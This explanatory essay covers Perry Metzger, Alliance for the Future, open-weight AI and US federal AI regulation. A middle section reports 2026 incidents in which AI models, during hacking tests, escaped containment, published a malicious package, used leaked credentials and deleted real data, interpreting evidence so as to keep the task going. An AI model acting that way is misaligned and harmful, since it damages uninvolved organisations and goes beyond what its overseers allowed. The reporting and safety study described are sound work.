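# Perry Metzger on open-weight AI and federal AI regulation

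## Perry Metzger, Alliance for the Future and their general case against early AI rules

Perry Metzger is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who chairs Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against what it calls panic about artificial intelligence. Since 2023, people in American AI policy have disagreed about whether the federal government should set rules for the most capable AI models before they do serious harm, or leave developers free and deal with harms as they appear. Supporters of early rules worry that advanced models will help criminals or hostile states build weapons, or will act in ways their makers cannot control. AFTF considers those worries speculative and expects early rules to do more damage than the dangers they address.

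Much of the dispute concerns who may hold a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download. A *closed model* stays on its owner's computers, and users reach it only through the company that runs it. AFTF prefers the term *open source AI*, meaning a model whose weights, code and training mechanisms are all public. Many people use the term loosely for any open-weight model, and AFTF sometimes does too. Its examples include Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models, Chinese systems whose developers publish the weights but not everything used to train them. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). It appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

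### Metzger's career and the start of AFTF

Alliance for the Future's *About Us* describes Metzger as a computer scientist, entrepreneur and consultant, and as founder and chief executive of a "stealth" AI startup, one that keeps its product secret. His older public record is in computer security. In August 1995, while the US government still restricted exports of strong encryption, he co-wrote two standards for protecting internet traffic. *IP Authentication using Keyed MD5* (Metzger and Simpson, 1995) specifies a way to check that a packet came from the right sender and arrived unaltered. The sender runs the packet and a secret key shared with the receiver through MD5, a function that reduces any input to a 128-bit fingerprint, and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation and detects tampering if the results differ.

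Karn, Metzger and Simpson (1995) specified in *The ESP DES-CBC Transform* how to encrypt a packet's contents with DES, then the US government's standard cipher. They warned that another researcher had already designed a million-dollar machine that could crack a DES key every three and a half hours. They thought Triple DES, a stronger variant, was probably the better choice even for information of moderate value.

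Metzger also ran the Cryptography mailing list, a discussion forum for people in the field. In 2003 he told subscribers that he was moving it to a machine at his new company, Metzger, Dowdeswell & Co. (Metzger, 2003, *ADMIN: The list has moved*). He was still moderating it in 2008, when he in effect apologised for a few weeks' absence (Metzger, 2008, *List moderation resuming*). The *Perry Metzger* page in the bibliography dblp lists security papers from 2011 that he wrote with Matt Blaze and others.

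AFTF mentions none of this in its profile, and the evidence that the 1990s engineer and the AI campaigner are the same man is indirect. The standards and the mailing-list messages carry the same e-mail address. The Dynamist's *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2023), a podcast episode with the campaigner as a guest, pointed listeners to his Substack, *Diminished Capacity*. An entry in the blog post *Post Health* (2004), headed "Perry Metzger's Undiminished Capacity", welcomed a new blog with "a misleading title" from someone famous for his output on mailing lists. The engineer and the campaigner are probably the same man, given the similarity between that heading and the Substack's name and the reference to mailing lists.

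His suspicion of government is also much older than the AI debate. Max More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, credited him with starting the Extropians' mailing list in 1991. The Extropians were technological optimists with strong libertarian leanings, and More was president of their institute. CryptoCoinsNews quoted Metzger describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist".

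AFTF's founding date is less clear. The Dynamist introduced Metzger as its founder on August 1, 2023, but CSPI Podcast's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (March 18, 2024) said Chau, a former machine learning engineer, had "recently established" it. The manifesto AFTF issued as a new organisation is undated, but it discusses the scandal over Google's Gemini image generator, which broke in February 2024. Metzger probably had the project under way by mid-2023, and it launched publicly with Chau in early 2024. Chau, who was its executive director, has since left. AFTF lists him among its alumni but doesn't say when he left.

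The other two board members are Jon Askonas and Guillaume Verdon. Askonas teaches politics at Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Verdon runs Extropic, an AI hardware company, and founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer, is AFTF's distinguished scholar, and Neil Siefring, a former senior House staffer, is a senior fellow. Metzger and Verdon both run AI businesses, so they have a commercial stake in light regulation. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is slightly relevant when AFTF accuses companies that support regulation of wanting rules to hurt their competitors.

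### The argument of March 2025

AFTF set out its case most fully on March 14, 2025, when it answered a White House request for views on a national AI plan. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) names no individual author, so the argument belongs to the organisation and nobody should quote it as Metzger's own words. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Technologies from agriculture to the internet have changed society "almost entirely to the better". Each also served crime and war, and AI will too, but the benefits will be far larger than the harms.
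2. Societies that hold back a technology end up at the mercy of those that adopt it. China has over four times America's population and, by AFTF's count, eight times its engineers, so the United States needs AI and robotics to keep its industrial and military lead.
3. A technology develops only where people may experiment. AFTF therefore wants *permissionless innovation*: people may build and release a technology without prior approval, and answer afterwards for harm. Google, Microsoft and Amazon grew up under that arrangement.
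4. AI is at an early stage, with little real-world experience behind it, and its worst dangers are guesses. Rules that rest on guesses will slow research without making anyone safer.

AFTF concludes that the risks of premature regulation "vastly outweigh" those of free development. It had argued in the manifesto that AI is a set of statistical methods that virtually every company will soon use, so licensing AI would be like licensing statistics. It had also argued that rules are hard to remove, which is a reason to resist them early.

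The conclusion compares two quantities, and AFTF estimates neither of them. AFTF's list of past technologies is also selective. It includes technologies that people kept and came to value, but leaves out leaded petrol, asbestos and nuclear weapons. Several of the successes it cites developed under the kind of prior approval that AFTF opposes. In the United States, aircraft makers need a certificate before an airliner may carry passengers, and drug companies need approval before they may sell a new medicine. Many economists argue that those systems are too slow, but that doesn't imply that aviation or medicine would have done better with no approval system.

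AFTF's appeal to ignorance has a similar problem. "We as yet can only speculate, often likely inaccurately, about potential risks," AFTF writes. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the risks are small. AFTF's better reply is that rules are hard to undo, so waiting keeps options open when nobody knows much. This works as long as the possible harms are reversible, but the people AFTF is arguing with mostly worry about irreversible harms.

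### Japan and nuclear power

AFTF bases its claim about holding back mainly on two historical cases. In one, it writes, Japan largely renounced Western technology and contact from 1603 until 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry's ships sailed into Edo Bay and the Japanese had no means of stopping them.

The date is wrong. Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun in 1603, and European merchants went on trading in Japan for decades. His successors issued the seclusion edicts in the 1630s. Even then, Dutch merchants kept a trading post at Nagasaki, and Japanese scholars used Dutch books to follow Western medicine and astronomy. The example still has some force, because Japan could not resist a modern navy after two centuries cut off from most foreign contact. But closing a country's borders is very different from asking an AI company to test a model before release. Japan also caught up within about fifty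 years of Commodore Perry's arrival, and its government founded many of the early factories itself, which fits poorly with a lesson about keeping government out.

The nuclear example is more relevant, and AFTF returns to it often. In its March 2025 response, AFTF wrote that "rigid, fear-driven regulation" nearly halted the building of American nuclear plants for "well over half a century". In the manifesto, it went further and called nuclear energy "banned as a policy choice" in the United States. The country has no such ban, and its reactors supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. The half-century claim doesn't fit either, since utilities finished dozens of reactors in the late 1970s and the 1980s.

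New orders for nuclear plants collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to much tougher rules. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, high interest rates made it expensive to finance projects that took a decade to build, and construction kept running over budget. Later, cheap natural gas made nuclear plants even less economical. Regulation also contributed, because regulators changed safety requirements while plants were being built, which forced builders to redo finished work. This happened more after Three Mile Island. The case therefore supports a modest version of AFTF's worry, that shifting rules can add heavily to the cost of a capital-intensive technology, but it doesn't show that regulation was what stopped nuclear power.

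AFTF also points to the deregulation of airlines, telecommunications and energy in the 1970s and 1980s. For airlines, at least, Congress ended federal control over fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and most of the AI proposals that AFTF opposes are safety rules.

### "Rigged experiments" and the incidents of 2026

AFTF calls the dangers speculative, so it needs to account for the research that purports to find them. It writes that a tiny group of safety researchers has produced a stream of papers that "largely consist of rigged experiments intended to produce the desired result", but it names no paper or experiment that could be checked. A milder complaint would have been fair, since many such experiments put a model in an invented situation where misbehaviour is the obvious move, and it is hard to know how far the results carry over to real use. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous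 and Slowly Diminishing*, a paper published by AFTF, argues against runaway self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress explodes within weeks. No such explosion has happened, but "slowly diminishing" is a poor description of progress since the paper came out.

Some unplanned evidence emerged in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Moyo, 2026, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records and on July 30 reported three break-ins at real organisations, found among 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, and examined the cases at length in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9.

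All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an e-mail address and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free disposable e-mail service and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

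Anthropic first explained the incident much as a sceptic would have, as an operational failure in which the models mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. By September it no longer thought that explanation was enough. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not much change what the model did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: a tendency to read evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and a willingness to do damage to finish it. An internal research model did stop its attack once it worked out that the target was real, but in most re-runs it continued.

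These follow-up studies are laboratory experiments, and someone who shares AFTF's suspicions could discount them. Anthropic is also cautious about them. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The break-ins themselves are harder to discount, because they affected real organisations and nobody staged them to make a point about AI safety. Anthropic favours slowing frontier development, which is the sort of motive AFTF warns about, but these findings reflect badly on its own products, and it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

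A better objection is that this was ordinary bad security. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But this objection does not cover the tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

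These incidents were far less serious than the catastrophes AFTF dismisses. The testers had told the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that normally ship with them. In its own four cases Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between models, and it thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A reader who thought human extinction by AI very unlikely in March 2025 could reasonably still think so. But AFTF's argument also depended on the dangers of AI in general being guesswork, and one of them, unauthorised damage by a capable model pursuing a task, no longer is. The incidents also fit poorly with AFTF's preference for punishing people who misuse AI and leaving the technology alone, because no human had set out to misuse anything.

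## The argument that open-weight models help competition and safety

AFTF wants the government to promote open-weight models as well as avoid restricting them. In its March 2025 response to the White House, it gave two main reasons: open models make it cheaper to build with AI, and Chinese companies were starting to dominate the supply. Many other supporters of open models argue that openness makes AI safer, but AFTF says little about this.

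### Cheaper entry and private use

Training a leading model takes a huge investment in chips, data and staff, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A startup that downloads an open-weight model therefore avoids the biggest expense. It can run the model on its own or rented computers and *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, such as a law firm's contracts. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price.

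American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average and put the possible savings from switching at $24.8 billion in 2025. Some customers who forgo those savings are probably paying for things a price comparison leaves out, such as reliability or better results on hard tasks. The discount is also smaller among the best models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on a general capability index, at 60% of the price.

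Open-weight models have attractions besides price. Alliance for the Future points out that some organisations need more privacy than a commercial AI provider can offer, or a model that works on a phone or an isolated device. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. Mozilla describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says an AI can truly be the user's property, free of a company's changing terms, only if its weights are open.

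This independence has limits. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so a startup can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it, and it depends on the original developer to keep releasing new ones. The largest open models also need specialised hardware. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) concluded that open weights are no panacea for democratising AI. That seems right, although a partial improvement is still worth having.

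AFTF adds that restrictions would favour incumbents, and it accuses unnamed companies of seeking regulation to hold back competitors. Restrictions could plausibly favour incumbents because compliance costs weigh less on a company with large revenues, and because rules that make developers responsible for what users do are especially hard on open developers, who can't monitor those users or cut them off.

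SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, raised the second problem. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists AFTF and Metzger among the bill's opponents. The same page quotes Jon Askonas, the AFTF board member, warning that open developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Few startups could afford a $100 million training run, so the bill would mostly have harmed them indirectly, if Meta or another large company had stopped releasing weights for them to build on.

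The accusation about incumbents' motives now looks weaker. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that in July 2026, Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed an industry letter against restricting open ones. Signing a letter takes little effort, but one wouldn't expect it from companies that wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors.

### Chinese models and the request for DARPA money

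AFTF warned in 2025 that if Chinese open models came to dominate, companies around the world would build on them and China's industry would gain. It also worried about censorship, because people use AI models as sources of information and Chinese models tend to answer politically sensitive questions in ways the Chinese Communist Party accepts. AFTF concluded that it would be dangerous to restrict American open models while other countries left theirs free.

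The first part of the warning has largely come true. By October 2026, Chinese labs were "the global default for open-weight AI", according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also found that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. But this happened without the restrictions AFTF feared. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The reason is more likely commercial, since the leading American labs make their money by selling access to closed models, while Chinese labs have more to gain from giving models away to win users abroad.

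The censorship worry is reasonable, but open weights provide a partial remedy. In early 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the result. If R1's weights had been closed, only DeepSeek could have done this. Most users won't retrain a model, though, and a slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal.

AFTF seems to have realised that freedom from regulation might not be enough, because it also asked the government to take "an active role" in encouraging open models and suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund research and development on them. Despite some tension, this request is compatible with its view that American technology companies prospered because they didn't need "the permission of bureaucrats". A developer can carry on without a grant, but not after being refused a licence.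 The request also has a good precedent, since DARPA paid for the network that grew into the internet.

But officials who hand out research money still have to decide which projects deserve it, and elsewhere in the same document AFTF shows little faith in official judgement about AI. A more practical problem is that DARPA's whole budget has been roughly $4 billion a year, which is small beside what the leading labs spend on computing. DARPA could pay for useful research on open models, but it probably couldn't keep an American one at the frontier year after year.

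### How openness is supposed to make AI safer

Statements by Metzger himself that openness makes AI safer are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns fear of regulation. Brian Chau, AFTF's former executive director, recalled in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 283* that when he started the organisation, people worried that the Biden administration's executive order "could damage open source". AFTF's own 2025 response goes little further than noting that researchers can study and improve an open model.

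Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Google and OpenAI signed, gives a fuller version of the argument. The letter first argues that if anyone can download a model, many more people can look for faults in it and develop safeguards. AFTF is not among the listed signatories, so the letter is not evidence of AFTF's position.

Independent researchers gain the most from open weights. Someone studying a closed model sees little beyond its answers, and the company can change the model or withdraw access in the middle of a project. With the weights, a researcher can record what happens inside the model as it works, alter part of it to see what changes, and let others repeat the experiment on the same model. The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which several free-market groups signed, says open models have been essential to safety research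 and to *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

The letter's signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If one company's model has a hidden flaw, or thieves steal it, or the company makes a bad decision, everyone who depends on it suffers. With many independent versions, no single company can switch the technology off or decide which topics it covers. But many products derived from one popular open model may inherit the same flaw.

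Finally, people defending computer systems need tools as good as the attackers'. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused on security grounds. It then turned to open models that it could run itself. Closed labs could fix this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but a company under attack would still have to wait for someone else's approval. The attack also came from closed models, so keeping their weights private had not prevented it.

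One good example doesn't show whether defenders generally gain more than attackers. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* puts the balance in defenders' favour at roughly 100 to 1, based on the "financial surface area" that needs defending. That measures how much there is to protect, which is very little evidence of who makes better use of the models.

### Why release is different from publishing software

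The most serious objection is that nobody can recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because their developers can't revoke or update the weights. The companies behind the industry letter acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can change it or shut it down the same day.

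AFTF's best argument for delaying regulation is that rules are hard to undo, but that argument also counts against releasing a model's weights, which is harder to undo than passing a law. If keeping options open matters, a developer who is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, since it can publish the weights later.

Supporters can reply that a closed lab controls only its own model. Anthropic can't revoke a competitor's weights, and American law can't easily stop a Chinese lab from publishing its own. That is a strong reason not to expect much from an American ban, but it doesn't show that any particular release is wise.

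Critics also point out that users with an open model's weights can remove its safeguards by retraining it to answer the dangerous requests that developers usually train models to refuse. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately fine-tuned them to lack safeguards. He reports that offenders who create sexual images of children prefer open models because they can use them offline, with little moderation.

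Nvidia defends the industry by saying that misuse is "not unique to open systems", and people do find ways around the safeguards of closed models. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, ban accounts and fix the weakness, while no one can do this to an altered model that someone runs at home.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by selecting its training data carefully. Casper says this makes the model about ten times more resistant to tampering. But current methods withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, and a competent team can exceed that with little difficulty.

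The comparison with open-source software has its own weakness. Programmers can read source code, and when someone finds a mistake, the maintainers correct it and users install the correction. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote, and reading them reveals almost nothing. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what the model does, and even then they may miss a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Without the training data, they also have trouble checking whether someone planted something harmful in it.

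Openness did not always make software secure. The Heartbleed bug sat for two years in OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the internet relied on, even though anyone could read the code. Inspection helps if capable people actually do it. Access to weights makes much better research possible, and safety would suffer if only the labs could do that research. But calling AI models "open source" suggests a level of scrutiny that they don't yet get.

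### Marginal risk

Much of this dispute is about *marginal risk*, the extra harm people would do if a model were released openly, beyond what they would do anyway with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a hundred websites already explain it. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used this test in its 2024 report on open weights.

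The answer therefore depends on which other models are available at the time. If an equally capable Chinese model can already be downloaded, an American release adds little danger. If the model would be the first open one able to find serious software flaws unaided, the added risk could be large, because the alternatives are closed models whose owners can monitor users. Nvidia's remark that misuse isn't unique to open systems doesn't settle this, because one kind of system can still carry much more risk than the other.

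The test is biased towards release because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of releases could each look harmless but together make a dangerous capability available to everyone. To be consistent, the test must also be applied to benefits. If similar models are already free to download, another one adds less competition as well as less danger.

The gap between open and closed models roughly shows how long the baseline takes to catch up. Mozilla measured it by the length of tasks that models can complete and found that open models trail by about 4.4 months. It also cites the research group Epoch AI, whose general capabilities index shows an average gap of about four months. Hedlin reports a July estimate from the UK AI Security Institute of four to seven months for cybersecurity alone. These estimates use different tests, so the differences between them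 may not mean much, and the gap resets with every release cycle.

A gap of about four months supports AFTF's competition argument, because customers can get close to the best available model without depending on a closed provider. It also weakens the case for restricting only American open models. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so withholding an American one would deny little to a criminal who can download Kimi K3. China's strength in open models also supports AFTF's fear of falling behind.

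The short gap alarms people worried about misuse, because an open model may gain a closed model's dangerous skill within about half a year, with safeguards that users can remove. But a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity still gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have an open model of similar strength. A rule that preserved or lengthened that gap would do some good even if it couldn't stop open models from catching up.

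AFTF's two goals also conflict. American open models currently add little risk partly because Chinese ones are ahead of them. If DARPA funding put an American model ahead, releasing it would add more risk, and the argument that attackers already have something just as good would no longer hold.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The industry letter appeared on July 24, 2026, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* reports that the letter had 35 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) later put the number at 235. The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions"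 on open models.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a reply, which Willison quotes, saying that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei was concerned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States, and that people might use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

The clearest disagreement was over *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The signatories defended it as a normal technique and wanted targeted remedies for unlawful copying. According to Willison's account of the reply, Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". American officials have accused Chinese companies of copying frontier models this way. If they are right, a successful crackdown could widen the gap between open and closed models, which would help Anthropic's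 business and give defenders more time.

The companies' positions match their commercial interests fairly well, but their arguments still need to be answered. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. However, Mozilla also signed, and described itself as a very different company from many of the other signatories.

On safety, the practical difference is mostly about timing. The signatories favour testing and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but if a harm is first demonstrated after release, it is too late to withdraw the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes several levels of access, with more openness for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment. For open weights, the assessment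 would have to include attempts to remove the safeguards and retrain the model, because criminals would use the altered version.

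## The 2023 executive order, licensing proposals and the rules AFTF prefers

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it required federal agencies to write guidance and reports. But, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order*, it also placed duties directly on companies building especially powerful models or computing clusters. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

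### What companies had to report

Under the text that the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a company had to report if it did any of the following:

- trained a model with more than 10^26 operations
- trained a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- acquired or built a cluster of machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

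A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Model developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from attack, who held the weights, and how the model did in *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Nobody had to obtain a licence, pass a test or wait for an answer before training or releasing a model.

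Developers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in a model (the numbers that make up its weights) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. The six is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the main threshold.

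The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and at least one open model crossed it. The nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, over twenty times the threshold. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, though the developers probably did most of the training while it was in force.

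### "Heavy-handed safety regulations"

Metzger's own view of the order is hard to find. Alliance for the Future complained in its March 2025 response that "the previous administration's heavy-handed safety regulations" had disproportionately hurt American innovators. The group didn't say which regulations it meant, but the order is the obvious candidate. Trump had already revoked the order, on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

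The phrase fits the order badly. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond pointed out that no company had trained a model with 10^26 operations when Biden signed it. His response appears in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), a collection by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and favours much stronger safety rules. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani found that every open model to date was well below the main threshold, and thought the order was good news for openness on balance.

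Another commentator in the collection claimed that the requirement that companies describe how they protect their weights amounted to a ban on large open models. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could comply by emailing to say it had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Brian Chau, speaking for himself a few months before AFTF's public launch, called limits based on compute "basically fine", but worried about what else the administration would do with a registry of models and data centres.

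AFTF would have a better case on biology. Evo 2 came from a nonprofit, and 10^23 operations is within reach of a well-funded academic group, although defenders of the order tended to say that it affected only a few giant corporations. Even so, writing a report takes much less work than training such a model.

The order also led to advice that AFTF had reason to welcome. Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights. In a July 2024 report, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised against restricting them at that time because it didn't think the evidence justified restrictions. It didn't rule them out for the future, and it recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

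### The worry that reporting would become permission

A more serious complaint was about what might follow the order. Nabeel Qureshi argued that regulations usually start out reasonable and then only tighten, as happened with the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and advocate of open models, thought that even an unchanged threshold would eventually cover small companies with no compliance staff, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". Narayanan and colleagues also thought that the registry might lead to licensing.

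Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He called the slippery-slope argument "usually valid" and the correct reason to worry about the order. But he thought a duty to report would take developers very little effort as long as it didn't expand beyond reporting. The developer of an obviously harmless model would only need to state the amount of compute, the data centre and the standard tests it had run. He didn't expect the requirement to grow into an undue burden, and he complained that the critics' only alternative was to do nothing indefinitely.

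This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Zvi Mowshowitz himself wanted the order to lead to stricter rules. In the same piece he wrote that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point". Opponents of licensing have good reason to resist a first step when its defenders openly hope for the next one. A reader of his newsletter pointed out that AI safety advocates reason the same way when they object before dangerous capabilities arrive.

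The requirement to report never became a requirement to get permission. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but didn't finalise it, and the order lasted less than fifteen months. AFTF's claim that rules are hard to remove is often true of acts of Congress, but a new president can cancel an executive order on his first day.

### How a compute threshold can miss the frontier

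Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If Biden's threshold were still in force, Anthropic wouldn't have to report those models, although they are far more capable than anything that existed when he set it. The owners of large clusters would still have to report their machines, but the government would learn little about the models from those reports.

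As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can start to cover small developers, as Ng feared, while better algorithms can let powerful models fall below it. The order told the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that thresholds help keep rules narrow but that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete. Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that the government might eventually have to lower the threshold. That would keep the most capable models covered, but it would also cover more developers, which is roughly what critics of the order feared.

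The alternative is to test what a model can do. Testing measures danger more directly than counting operations does, but it is slower and more expensive, and it can't begin until the model exists.

### How licensing would affect open models

*Licensing* means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted companies to be legally liable for harm. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill that would have created a new federal agency and required permits for the models of greatest concern, identified partly by training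 compute.

A licensing system can stop open releases without banning them. A regulator can require the owner of a closed model to watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but the developer of an open-weight model can't promise to do either. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether the model would be safe in anyone's hands, after any retraining, and a cautious official would often refuse a licence. Liability can have the same effect, and Narayanan and colleagues say that serious enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights. They also doubt that licensing would work for long, because as training gets cheaper, more people can do it without a licence, and stopping them would take "increasingly draconian global surveillance".

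More recently, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier labs, with evaluators working inside the labs. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and he suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A power to block training is milder than licensing if developers may proceed unless the government objects, but a company about to spend billions of dollars would probably want to hear from the government first. Since the proposal is for frontier labs, it would not apply to most developers of open models until they caught up.

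### The charge of regulatory capture

AFTF accuses some companies of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called Biden's order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*.

This is a weak description of the order. The main threshold applied to the largest developers, not their smaller competitors. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus.AI, called the order "a bit ridiculous", but even she wrote, in a post Mowshowitz collected, that "if anything, this isn't good for OpenAI". Biden also told agencies to promote competition in AI and told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power.

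The charge is more plausible against licensing. Compliance would burden small companies, and a licensing agency would probably have to hire many of its experts from the leading labs. But large AI companies have often fought strict rules. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, complained of the companies' "furious lobbying" against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if they expected to benefit from it.

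David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the same argument in late 2026 when he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Anthropic might well gain if the government slowed its competitors, but the plan would restrict Anthropic too. We also can't judge from Anthropic's motives whether outside testing would catch dangerous models.

### The voluntary tests of June 2026

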